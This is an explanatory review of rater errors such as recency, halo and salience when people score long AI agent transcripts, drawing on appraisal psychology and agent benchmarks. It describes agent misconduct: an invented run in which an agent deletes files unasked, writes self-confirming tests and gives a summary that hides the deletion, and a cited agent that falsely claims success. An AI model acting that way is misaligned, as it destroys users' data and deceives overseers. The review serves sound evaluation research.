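# Rater errors in human evaluation of long AI agent runs

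## How people rate agent runs, and what counts as an error

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, to work through a task one action at a time. People called raters read the records of this work and score it, and their scores help train new models, rank existing ones and inform decisions about safety. A rater error is a systematic pattern in the scores that comes from the rater and not from the work. Psychologists have studied these errors in managers' ratings of employees since the 1920s. Four matter most for long records. Recency and primacy, usually treated as a pair, mean giving late or early moments more weight than they merit. Halo means letting one impression shift the scores for separate qualities. Salience error means overweighting vivid events and missing quiet ones. Severity is how strict a rater is compared with other raters of the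 same work.

Researchers began asking much more recently whether these errors appear when people rate AI agents, and most of their hypotheses come from workplace research. *Performance appraisal and performance management* (DeNisi and Murphy, 2017) reviews a hundred years of that research under eight headings: scale formats, criteria for evaluating ratings, training, reactions to appraisal, the purpose of rating, rating sources, demographic differences and cognitive processes. The questions about scale formats, criteria, training and cognitive processes also apply to agents, though the answers may not. Reactions to appraisal probably do not apply, which removes much of what makes appraisal hard in an office.

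### What a run contains, and who reads it

An agent run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of an agent's work on one task: its messages, its reasoning if the developer shows it, its tool calls, their results and the final output. A step is one action and its result. For a web agent, a step might be a click, the agent's stated reason for it, and a screenshot of the resulting page.

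Runs get long. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in a terminal, covers 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps, about 35 steps a run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. (Datasets cut runs into steps differently, so the two figures compare only roughly.)

Raters can be students, experienced professionals or the agent's own users. Zhang and colleagues used 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, hired three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, who practised on sample runs and discussed the results before they started. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) collected feedback from users of coding agents and found that these users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 on four of seven groups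 of tasks, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven coding benchmarks.

The time spent on each run varies between studies. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which looks at false statements by agents in industrial workflows, spent 8 to 12 minutes on a run. Pisupati and colleagues report about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-science run. In *TRAIL* (2025), raters labelled every step in sequence and then rated the whole run. The labelling took 30 to 40 minutes per run, and four rounds of verification brought the total to roughly two hours.

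### What the ratings are for

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 web-agent runs that four language models produced on five sets of tasks. Six experts who research web agents read the goal, the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. They then answered yes or no to whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it looped through actions that made no progress. When raters disagreed, they talked until they had a clear answer. A second rater also labelled one model's runs on one set of tasks, and the two raters agreed on success 89.3% of the time. That figure covers only success, which is likely the easiest of the three questions.

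These labels serve as a benchmark for automatic methods. Simple rules had been the usual method, but they were too literal. In one task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the rule marked it wrong for answering in a full sentence instead of with just "Acadia National Park". The rules found only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful.

The same labels calibrate model judges, which are language models that score other systems' runs. In 2025, none of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested reached 70% precision, so the experts had labelled more than three in ten of the runs each judge passed as failures. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured higher precision, 77 to 89%, for newer judges that write out their answers, on 292 of the runs, but these judges recognised only 35 to 65% of the true successes. Every judge still had difficulty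 with side effects. Only 19 of those runs had a human label for side effects, so if the experts had overlooked even a few cases, the judges' scores on that question would change noticeably, and the error could not be detected from the scores.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a judge that builds on AgentRewardBench's questions. A new agent is trained only on the runs that this judge labels successful.

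Developers also use human preferences in training. Raters compare two outputs, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which one people would choose. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, trained one on 1,130 comparisons of plans for undoing damage that an agent had caused. Although the raters read only short written plans, not full runs, agreement between pairs of raters had a kappa of just 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, which may be right, but careless reading would also lower agreement. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, propose collecting votes on whole runs. A judge watches replays of two agents doing the same task, without knowing which is which, and picks one, declares a tie, rejects both or abstains. The paper presents a design and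 reports no measurements of real systems. There is even less data on what commercial developers do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data.

The remaining use is safety review. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and its evaluators read transcripts to find out what a score means. AISI's *Transect* (2026), which announces a tool for this work, points out that readers can learn little from a final score about which approaches an agent tried or where it got stuck, and that reconstructing this from a long transcript can take a lot of time and expertise.

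### An invented run of sixty steps

A made-up example will help distinguish the errors. The owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to add a page that exports the records of all customers except those who have withdrawn consent to be contacted.

- At step 8 the agent misreads the requirement. It takes "withdrawn consent" to mean "closed their account" and builds on that from then on.
- At step 21 it deletes a folder of old invoice templates that it considers unused. Nobody asked for this, and there is no backup.
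- Around step 40 it does sound work: it traces a fault in how the shop stores dates and repairs it cleanly.
- At step 60 it writes a confident summary. The export is complete and all tests pass. They do pass, because the agent wrote them from its own misreading. The summary omits the deletion.

An accurate rater would fail this run on the task, mark the deletion as a serious side effect and give credit for the repair.

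### Four stages of a rating

Appraisal researchers have divided rating into collecting information, processing it and making a judgment, a division that *Rating Accuracy in Performance Decisions* (2015) takes from Ilgen and Favero (1985). For long transcripts, it needs to be split further into four stages: noticing, remembering or recording, combining, and scoring. Remembering or recording is a separate stage because retaining what one has read is a task in itself when the reading takes an hour.

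Salience error arises at the noticing stage. Raters are more likely to notice a delete command, which stands out from the text around it, than the misreading at step 8, which is one sentence of plausible reasoning among hundreds. Halo error can also start at this stage, if a rater who has decided the agent is competent reads the later steps more charitably.

In many projects, a model now helps find the errors. For *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed each complete run and settled every label. The raters in *Counsel* saw only runs in which a model judge had flagged at least one error, and they labelled only the flags. Pisupati and colleagues say they chose this design to save labour, but it meant that errors no judge flagged were never labelled. If the judge had flagged the deletion at step 21 but missed the error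 at step 8, even a perfectly careful rater would have confirmed the deletion and left step 8 unlabelled.

Recency and primacy effects arise mainly when raters have to remember the run. At step 60, a rater who takes no notes has the summary fresh in mind but read step 8 most of an hour ago. Raters who record each step as they read, as those for *TRAIL* did, should rely less on memory.

Combining is harder to specify, because no formula determines how much a clean repair should count against a lost folder, and adding up good and bad steps would not work. *CUARewardBench* (2025) includes labels for bad actions inside successful runs and good actions inside failed ones, because it treats the success of a run and the correctness of its steps as separate matters. A rater who keeps them less separate will let the outcome influence how they judge the steps, or the steps influence how they judge the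 outcome. Halo has most of its effect at this stage. Recency can also have an effect here, since a rater may remember step 8 perfectly and still give the ending more weight.

Severity arises at the scoring stage. Two raters can agree on every fact about the sixty steps, and on how much each matters, and still give the run different scores, such as a 2 and a 4. The classic remedies also act at different stages. Diaries help with recording, scales that describe observable behaviour help with scoring, and training to a shared standard is meant to help with both combining and scoring.

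### Why error and inaccuracy differ

If a rater gives the sixty-step run low marks for following instructions, care with files and communication, the marks may reflect halo, or they may be correct because the agent did badly on all three.

Rating accuracy means closeness to a reference score that someone has set by better means, such as expert consensus or a check of the final state. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that a single figure for accuracy mixes up four different things. The setting was people predicting how others would answer a questionnaire, and appraisal researchers later took the scheme over for ratings. In terms of agent runs, the four components are these:

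- Elevation: is the rater's average, over all runs and all qualities, at the right level?
- Differential elevation: does the rater place the better runs above the worse ones overall?
- Stereotype accuracy: does the rater know which qualities agents in general are good and bad at?
- Differential accuracy: once the other three are accounted for, does the rater see the particular strengths and weaknesses of each run?

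The squared errors on these four add up to the total squared error, so raters with very different faults can have the same total. Here are invented scores for two runs on two qualities.

| | Run A, instructions | Run A, code | Run B, instructions | Run B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Strict rater | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Flat rater | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both raters are off by one point in every cell. All of the strict rater's error is elevation, so adding a point to each score corrects it. The flat rater has the right average, the right overall level for each run and the right level for each quality, but the scores don't show what distinguishes the runs, and no correction can recover that. Which error does more harm depends on how the ratings are used. Cronbach observed that ranking removes differences in level and spread, so a strict rater does no harm when the task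 is to pick the better of two runs, but would badly distort a published success rate.

Cronbach calculated that a judge's squared error is lowest when the spread of the judge's scores equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between those scores and the true ones. At a correlation of .5, that is half the true spread. A judge who cannot tell the cases apart should give them all the same score. The flat rater above has an average squared error of 1, while someone who picked 2 or 4 at random would average 2. Yet bunching scores together, known as range restriction, is one of the classic rater errors.

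In the data, the usual indices of rater error barely correlate with accuracy. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants and compared indices of halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four measures of accuracy. The average correlation was .05. They looked for conditions under which the indices worked better, found none, and advised against using the indices as indirect signs of accuracy.

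*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three journals and found that researchers defined and calculated the same rater errors inconsistently. A deeper problem is that every index of these errors assumes something about true performance. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of one manager who hands out 4s and 5s and another who hands out 2s and 3s. The first may be lenient, the second may be severe, or the first may have better staff. The example comes from the side of a published debate that wanted to abolish ratings, which included Murphy, but the logic holds regardless.

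There is also little sign of a general talent for rating. In *Relationship between observational accuracy and accuracy in evaluating performance* (1982), 44 undergraduates watched videotapes of four lecturers, rated how often each one did certain things, and then evaluated the teaching. Accuracy about the behaviour was related to accuracy in the evaluation on three of Cronbach's four components, so noticing what happened does seem to affect how accurately people score it. But doing well on one type of accuracy did not predict doing well on the others.

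To show that raters of agent runs erred, a researcher needs a reference score, or an experiment that changes one thing (such as the order of the steps) and leaves the work the same. Correlated or generous scores are not enough. Appraisal researchers had to create their own reference scores. One study, *Individual differences correlates of accuracy in evaluating others' performance effectiveness*, used 16 videotaped, scripted performances of five to nine minutes, with expert ratings as the "true scores". Agent runs are easier in one respect, because researchers can often inspect the final state or rerun the tests, though the sixty-step run shows why tests that the agent wrote need caution.

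Raters also seem to agree fairly well about whole runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of raters judging whether an agent had completed its task agreed on 89 to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. Raters agree much less about where a run went wrong. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, pairs of raters named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs the answers were more than 20 steps apart. A reference score for single steps is therefore much less reliable than one for the outcome.

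### A manager's year and a rater's hour

A manager writing an annual review has to recall a year of someone's work, gather reports from others who saw parts of it, set aside old judgments and irrelevant knowledge, and reduce all of this to a few scores, usually with little or no training. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that managers spend about 210 hours a year on appraisal and related activities. Managers also have reasons to inflate ratings. High ratings keep relationships pleasant, bring rewards to the staff and make the manager look good, and organisations rarely punish inflation.

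The transcript rater has none of those relationships and can scroll back through the whole record. But the rater has perhaps half an hour, may never have seen the software, and faces far more text than anyone could read closely in that time. Any conclusions drawn here from these differences are predictions rather than research findings.

The most familiar cause of differences in rater severity, having to face the person afterward, should not apply when people rate an agent. Raters can still differ in severity when each has their own idea of what a 3 means.

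Halo could be weaker or stronger in ratings of agent runs. The rater has no friendship with the agent or grudge against it, and a design like CoArena's also hides which system did the work. But raters who cannot judge the code have to rely on something else, such as how fluent and confident the prose is, so halo should be stronger when the rater knows less about the material.

Being able to scroll back should greatly reduce recency errors, provided that raters do it. Time pressure discourages this, and so does the way runs end. Unlike an employee's year, many agent runs close with the agent's own account of how well everything went, which the rater reads last. Such accounts can mislead model judges. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the statement. People may be warier than models.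 The end of a run is also a poor place to look for the cause of a failure. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the finish.

The transcript rater will probably do worst on salience. With more text and less time, a rater is more likely to focus on whatever stands out, and a complete record doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for. A text search for delete commands would find step 21 in seconds, but to find step 8, the rater has to compare the shop owner's request, word by word, with the agent's interpretation of it.

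## Recency and primacy: when the order of steps changes the rating

Recency and primacy are order effects, meaning that the same material gets a different rating when the rater sees it in a different order. Psychologists have studied them since 1946, when Solomon Asch gave people lists of a stranger's character traits and found that the first traits had more influence on their impressions.

An experiment from 1968 is closer to rating an agent run. Jones and four colleagues had participants watch someone attempt 30 hard multiple-choice problems and get 15 right. Most of the right answers came early in one version and late in another. Smith (2009) reports in *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability* that participants who watched the early starter thought the person more able, expected them to do better on a second set of problems, and remembered more correct answers than those who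 watched the late starter. Jones and his colleagues had expected people to give credit for improvement. They repeated the experiment on film, so that only the order differed, and got the same result.

Three years later, Jones and Welsh found the opposite. Their participants followed two students in a game of strategy. One fell behind at first and drew level by the end, while the other started well and got worse. Participants judged the improver to be smarter. Jones and Welsh attributed the difference between the studies to learning. Players can improve during a game, so the later rounds are a better guide to ability, whereas people mostly either know the answer to a quiz problem or don't.

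### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed the belief-adjustment model to predict which of the two effects will appear. It treats a judgment as a running impression that moves with each new item of evidence:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

- Sₖ is the impression after k items.
- Sₖ₋₁ is the impression just before the latest item, also called the anchor.
- xₖ is the latest item, and s(xₖ) is how good or bad this particular person takes it to be.
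- wₖ is the weight of the item, which sets how far the impression moves.
- R is the reference point with which the person compares the item.

R is the point the rater compares each item with, and it depends on the kind of judgment. For an estimate, such as the quality of a run on a scale from 0 to 1, R is the rater's current impression, Sₖ₋₁. For a verdict, such as whether the agent completed its task, R is a fixed neutral point, so each item counts for or against a yes verdict.

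Estimates are easier to work through. With R equal to Sₖ₋₁, the formula becomes a weighted average of the old impression and the new item:

Sₖ = (1 − wₖ)Sₖ₋₁ + wₖs(xₖ)

Suppose a rater reads ten steps and w stays at 0.3. The tenth step has a weight of 0.30 in the final rating. The ninth step's weight was also 0.30 at first, but the update at step ten multiplied it by 0.7, leaving 0.21. Nine later updates reduce the first step's weight to 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 0.012. The last step therefore counts nearly 25 times as much as the first.

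The formula doesn't force this result. If w falls as 1/k, so that the second step enters with a weight of 1/2, the third with 1/3 and so on, the final impression is the plain average and all ten steps count equally. Recency appears when w falls more slowly than that, and primacy when it falls faster. (The constant 0.3 is only an illustration. Over sixty steps it would give the last ten steps 97% of the weight, which is hard to believe of anyone.)

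A second version of the model covers people who judge only after they have seen everything. They use the first item as the anchor, then make a single adjustment for all the later items together. With the same w of 0.3, the first step keeps a weight of 0.70 and the other nine share the remaining 0.30, so the first step counts 21 times as much as any other.

| Weight in the final rating | Update after each step, w = 0.3 | One adjustment at the end, w = 0.3 | Plain average |
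|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.012 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Step 5 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Step 9 | 0.210 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Step 10 | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.100 |

(The first column adds up to slightly less than 1 over the ten steps, because the impression that the rater had before reading anything keeps a weight of 0.028.)

The basic prediction is therefore recency when people rate after each item and primacy when they give one rating at the end. But people who give only a final rating may still update along the way. Hogarth and Einhorn thought they do this when each item is unfamiliar or contains a lot of information, because saving it all for the end would take too much effort. Complex material should then produce recency even with a single final rating. In a long series, however, each new item is a small fraction of what the person has already seen, and people get tired, so the weight w given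 to new items drops and the early items dominate.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model assumes that bad news lowers a good impression more than a poor one, and that good news raises a poor impression more than a good one. When the evidence is mixed, as it usually is in agent runs, whatever comes second therefore has the larger effect. If all the evidence in a short series points the same way, the model mostly predicts no order effect.

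### How well the predictions hold

Hogarth and Einhorn sorted 76 earlier experiments by these conditions. The counts below come from the table that Smith reproduces.

| Material | One rating at the end | A rating after each item |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | 19 primacy, 5 recency, 3 neither | 16 recency |
| Short and complex | 1 primacy, 7 recency, 1 neither | 2 recency |
| Long and simple | 12 primacy, 2 recency | 2 primacy |
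| Long and complex | 2 primacy, 1 recency, 1 neither | 2 recency |

Across all the material, final ratings showed primacy in 34 experiments, recency in 15 and no effect in 5, while ratings after each item showed recency in 20 of 22. Hogarth and Einhorn already knew these results when they built their model, so its close match with them is not a test of the model.

The overall rating of an agent run belongs in the bottom row, in the column for one rating at the end. Only four of the 76 experiments are there, and their results conflict. The model does not make a firm prediction for this case either, because complexity makes recency more likely and length makes primacy more likely.

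Even a run with many steps may not count as a long series. Hogarth and Einhorn called a series short if it had 2 to 12 items and long if it had 17 or more, because the existing experiments fell into those two groups. Greenlees and colleagues, who showed people eight clips of a soccer player, later pointed out that each clip contained three separate skills, which would make the series long (24 items) instead of short (8). Similarly, a sixty-step agent run is long if the rater takes in each step separately, but short if the rater thinks of it as five or six phases, such as reading the request, exploring the files and building the export.

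Later experiments partly support the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with mixed evidence, as predicted, and stronger recency when the good and bad items were further apart. The effect persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task. But in the soccer study, Greenlees and colleagues found primacy whether people rated the player after every clip or only at the end. Smith ran a similar experiment with ultimate frisbee players and found primacy when people gave one final rating, but no order effect when they gave a rating after each clip.

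Forgetting can't fully explain order effects. In *The independence of evaluative and item information*, 80 undergraduates read four items about each of several people. Those who rated the person after every item gave the latest item the most weight, while those who gave a single rating at the end showed slight primacy. But when asked to recall the items, participants in all the rating conditions remembered the first and last ones best, so what they remembered did not determine how much each item counted in the rating. Letting raters scroll back through an agent run may therefore reduce order effects less than one would hope.

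Interruptions also affect ratings. In another of Smith's experiments, 150 frisbee players rated a player's ability on a ten-point scale after watching clips that went from good to bad or from bad to good. Without a break, the average rating was 5.76 when the good clips came first and 4.88 when the bad clips came first, which is primacy. A second group stopped halfway to work on a tactics exercise, and their averages were 4.96 and 6.20, so the later clips counted for more. Fatigue seems to have the opposite effect. In a study by Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), students who had just sat an exam relied more on their first impressions of a job applicant than rested students did. Raters of long runs presumably get both tired and interrupted, but published descriptions of rating projects rarely give enough detail to tell when either happened.

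### Ratings of people at work

Studies of performance ratings are closer to the purpose of agent ratings, though they deal with people. Highhouse and Gallo (1997) had participants watch a job candidate in two role-play exercises. The second exercise influenced the ratings more, whether participants rated after each exercise or only once. According to Smith, Highhouse and Gallo's explanation was that the material was complex enough to make everyone update their judgments as they watched.

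Steiner and Rain (1989) showed raters samples of an employee's work either on consecutive days or all in one session. Rosales, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2021), in *Influence of measurement type and the moment of occurrence of low performance*, report that poor work at the end affected the ratings when raters saw the samples on consecutive days. Their account of the single-session result is inconsistent. They report in one place that good work at the end influenced the rating, and in another that there was no recency effect. The consecutive-day result is clearer, but that setup is more like a manager observing an employee over a year than a rater reading a transcript for an hour.

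Rosales and colleagues ran an experiment whose format is unusually close to transcript reading. They gave 146 students a booklet describing five working days of an invented office employee, who did adequate work on three days and poor work on two. The poor days came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The students read the booklet and rated the employee in a session of about an hour. The results showed a primacy effect, although the researchers had hypothesized recency. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for the employee's assigned tasks was 4.7 when the poor days came first and 5.4 when they came in the middle or at the end.

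These students' ratings also show that an order effect is not the same as inaccuracy. Three experts had agreed on reference scores for the employee. For the assigned tasks, the reference score was 4.93, and order did not affect how close the students came to it. For helpfulness and similar conduct, the reference score was 3.5. Students who read about the poor days first gave an average of 4.4, and those who read about them last gave 4.9. Nearly everyone rated too generously, so giving extra weight to a bad start brought the ratings closer to the reference score. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that these raters had no bias.

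Later work can also change how people rate earlier work. The 183 participants in *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986) watched three videotaped lectures, an average one followed by either two good ones or two poor ones. Some rated the lectures immediately and others after a delay. Among those who waited, the average lecture got better ratings if good lectures had followed it and worse ratings if poor ones had. The paper's explanation is that raters recall behaviour that fits their general impression, which later performance alters.

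This matters for step ratings. A person who reads a whole agent run and then goes back to label individual steps is in a position similar to that of the delayed group, except that the steps are still there to reread. If the final third of the run went badly, a mediocre step near the beginning may look worse than it did on first reading. (Knowing whether the agent succeeded can have a similar effect, which comes up again under halo.)

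The quality of earlier work can also push the rating of later work in the opposite direction, which is called a contrast effect. In *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance*, 82 people watched three lectures, and an average lecture got higher ratings after poor ones. This finding is less secure because Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, compared the standard design of such experiments with two alternatives and argued that it has flaws that make the results ambiguous.

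### The order of the runs themselves

Raters usually judge a batch of runs, and the order of the batch can also affect their ratings. *Save the last dance for me* (2005) found that later acts in the Eurovision Song Contest got higher ratings, whether the rules had judges score each act immediately or wait until every act had performed. Ratings also rose with position in the World and European figure skating championships, where judges score each skater straight after the performance.

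Each skater gets a separate score, so this is not recency in the sense of the belief-adjustment model. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, attribute effects of this kind to calibration. Judges have to work out how to translate what they see into points on the scale, and at the start of a series they have little idea of how good the field is.

A rater who opens the first of forty agent runs has the same difficulty. A skating final happens in only one order, but a rating project can give each rater the runs in a different random order, so any advantage of coming late averages out over raters. The advantage remains if one person rates each run once and the new model's runs always come at the end of the batch.

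### Three studies of short AI conversations

Evidence on AI systems comes from conversations, and it conflicts. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with one of four chatbots, the largest of which had 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Each side wrote six messages. The crowdworkers marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like and interesting as it arrived, then scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. In a regression of the final score on the six earlier ratings, later replies generally had larger coefficients. Smith, Hsu and colleagues suggest that people may have remembered the latest replies more strongly.

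There are at least two other explanations. Every conversation opened with the message "Hi!", and Smith and colleagues note that the first exchanges tended to be greetings and pleasantries, which are hard to judge. If a rating of "Hello, how are you?" carries little information about the chatbot, its coefficient should be small even for a fair rater. The crowdworkers also rated each reply before giving a final score, and the belief-adjustment model predicts recency under that condition. People who gave only a final score might have weighed the replies differently.

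Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, also found that raters gave extra weight to the end. They took 40 conversations about movie recommendations, in which a person had written the recommender's side, and had five people rate three replies from each, then the conversation as a whole. A successful suggestion in the last of the three replies affected the overall impression more than one in the earlier replies. About 11% of the written reasons for the overall ratings mentioned success in the last exchange. But giving most of the credit to the suggestion that finally worked is arguably correct, because the purpose of such a conversation is to find a movie that the other person accepts.

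The third study, by contrast, suggests that early replies count more. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, used 1,131 conversations from late 2021 and early 2022, in which people put their own questions to a search assistant, again played by a human. They used only the ratings of individual replies to predict which of two conversations the same user had found more satisfying. Predictions improved when early replies got more weight, but the gain was small. In the simplest model, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 87.4% with the users' own ratings, and from 64.6% to 67.1% with outside annotators' ratings. Chu and colleagues mark neither gain as statistically significant.

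The conflict may come from the tasks. In a search conversation, the user's main question probably comes first and the follow-ups matter less, whereas a recommendation comes last. It may also come from the procedures, since raters in the search study went through the whole conversation before rating any part of it, while the crowdworkers who chatted with the bots rated as they went. The three studies can't show which difference caused the conflict, because none of them varied the order of anything.

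All three also use conversations from 2022 or earlier with only a few exchanges each, which makes them very different from agent runs. A recency effect over six chatbot replies could grow over 150 steps, or it could turn into primacy, as the belief-adjustment model would suggest for a long series.

### When the ending deserves more weight

Unequal weights are not necessarily an error. The plain average in the table above is the right standard only if all the steps matter equally and none changes the meaning of another, which is rarely true of agent runs. An agent that breaks a test at step 15 and repairs it at step 30 has done less harm than one that leaves it broken, so the rater needs to consider the later step when judging the earlier one.

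How much weight the end deserves depends on the question:

- For whether the agent completed the task, the final state decides almost everything. A rater who ignored fifty clumsy steps and checked the finished export page against the request would be right to do so.
- For side effects, position should not matter in itself. In the invented run for the online shop, losing the invoice templates at step 21 is exactly as bad as losing them at step 59, provided nobody restores them.
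- For the cause of a failure, the ending deserves little weight, since the decisive error usually comes much earlier.

A rater who weights the steps the same way for all three questions will therefore get at least one of them wrong. For example, a rater who rightly focused on the final state to judge success may then judge side effects with the same steps in mind.

The agent's closing summary deserves no extra weight for coming last, because the rater still has to check it against the final state. In the shop example, a rater who gave extra weight to step 60 would be relying more on a summary that omits the deletion.

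Recency is hard to demonstrate in ordinary ratings. If a regression on a thousand agent runs gave late steps larger coefficients than early ones, the cause could be raters who forget the beginning, or who follow the peak-end rule, by which people judge an episode largely by its most intense moment and its end. But careful raters who look at the outcome would produce the same coefficients.

### A reversed-order test

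To separate the bias from good judgment, a researcher needs runs whose last steps are no more informative than the earlier ones. One way is to give an agent a series of independent jobs. The shop owner might ask for ten, such as correcting a price, resizing a photo, and adding a supplier's address. The researcher selects runs in which the agent did five jobs well and five badly, then prepares two versions of each transcript, one with the good jobs first and one with the bad jobs first. Within each job, the steps stay in their original order. Different raters see each version and give the run an overall rating.

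Because the work is identical, the two versions should get the same rating on average. A rater who scores the version that ends well higher shows recency, and one who favors the version that starts well shows primacy. The models above illustrate the extremes. Suppose a good job is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the rater starts from a neutral 0.5. A rater who updates after every job with w at 0.3 would give 0.15 to the version that starts well and 0.85 to the version that ends well. One who anchors on the first job and makes a single adjustment, with the same w, would give them 0.83 and 0.17. A fair rater would give both 0.5. Real effects should be much smaller, as with the frisbee players, whose averages differed by less than a point on a ten-point scale.

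The researcher has to remove timestamps, step numbers and remarks such as "as in the previous job", because they would reveal the reordering. The agent's closing summary also has to be removed, or reworded so that the same summary fits both versions. Raters should be asked to rate the finished work rather than the agent's ability, because a rater who sees ten jobs go from bad to good might reasonably infer that the agent was learning from its mistakes. Jones and Welsh's participants had a similar reason to favour the player who improved.

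The number of raters needed is manageable. The gap between the frisbee players' averages was about 0.8 standard deviations. An experiment with one rating per person would need roughly 100 people for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size. It would need fewer if each person rated several runs, some in each order, and never saw the same run twice.

A second set of runs, in which the jobs form a chain and the last step reveals whether the whole chain worked, would show whether raters give the ending more weight when they should. Good raters would give it more weight in this set than in the set of independent jobs. Raters who gave it the same extra weight in both sets would be following a habit, even if that habit suited the chained runs.

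No one appears to have published such an experiment on long agent runs, so it is not known whether early or late steps affect their ratings more, if either does. A project that corrected for recency based on the workplace studies might make its ratings worse.

The steps of an ordinary run can't be reordered this way because each builds on the last. The closest substitute is to compare pairs of runs that contain the same mistake at different points and finish in the same state. The unwanted deletion could come at step 8 in one run and at step 52 in the other. This works for self-contained damage like a lost folder, but not for the misread request, because a misreading at step 8 affects everything the agent builds afterwards, while one at step 52 would affect only the last few steps.

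## Halo: when one impression colours every score

Halo makes a rater's scores for separate qualities of a run more similar. In the invented run for the online shop, a rater who admires the repair around step 40 might give the agent 4 out of 5 for care with files, despite the deletion at step 21.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the error in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, gives some of his figures. One judge's scores for the intelligence of 137 aviation cadets correlated .58 with the same judge's scores for leadership, .64 with those for character and even .51 with those for physique. When eight judges rated the same men, their scores for general ability as an officer and for flying ability had an average correlation of .67. The handbook attributes these correlations to judges rating people they like high on every desirable trait.

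The figure for physique does look too high. But as Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect*, correlations between ratings can't prove that halo exists, because people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. So they ran an experiment, filming two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Each of 118 students watched one of the interviews, which lasted about seven minutes.

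Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half the first group disliked his accent, compared with the overwhelming majority of the second. Another 34 students watched the films with the sound off and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both, so he had not just smiled more in one of them.

Most students denied that liking or disliking him had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. So asking raters of agent runs whether an impression swayed them is unlikely to reveal much.

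### True and illusory halo

Some qualities are correlated, so similar scores for them can be correct. William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, distinguished this true halo from illusory halo, the extra similarity that raters add.

Cooper expected true halo to be fairly high in ratings of work, because the parts of one job have more in common than personality traits do. *Rating Delay* (Tallarigo, 1988) describes a study in which Cooper compared ratings of videotaped work with expert true scores. The pattern of correlations among the ratings closely matched that among the true scores (r = .89), and was less similar to people's beliefs about which qualities resemble each other (r = .55). The raters had scored each tape straight after watching it, which may have helped.

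Ratings of job performance also contain both kinds of halo. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, pooled 90 years of studies and estimated that halo inflated the correlations between different aspects of performance by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when colleagues did. After they corrected for halo and three other sources of error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance, so people who are good at one part of a job do tend to be good at the rest.

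Competence and caution may go together in an experienced colleague, but it is less clear that they go together as closely in an agent. An agent can write excellent code and also delete things it shouldn't, so a rater who assumes that a competent agent is also careful could be applying a belief about people to agents.

### The halo model

A simple model shows how an impression changes the scores:

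Rᵢⱼ = Tᵢⱼ + Gᵢ + Eᵢⱼ

- Rᵢⱼ is the rater's score for run i on quality j.
- Tᵢⱼ is the true quality.
- Gᵢ is the rater's general impression of the run, which goes into every score for that run.
- Eᵢⱼ is noise, which is separate for each score.

Suppose that each true quality has a variance of 1, any two qualities have a true correlation of 0.2, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The impression is unrelated to the true qualities. A correlation is the covariance divided by the variance (when both scores have the same variance), so without any impression the scores for two qualities correlate at

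0.2 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.13

Noise has made the qualities look less related than they are. If the impression has a variance of 0.5, it adds that amount to both the covariance and the variance:

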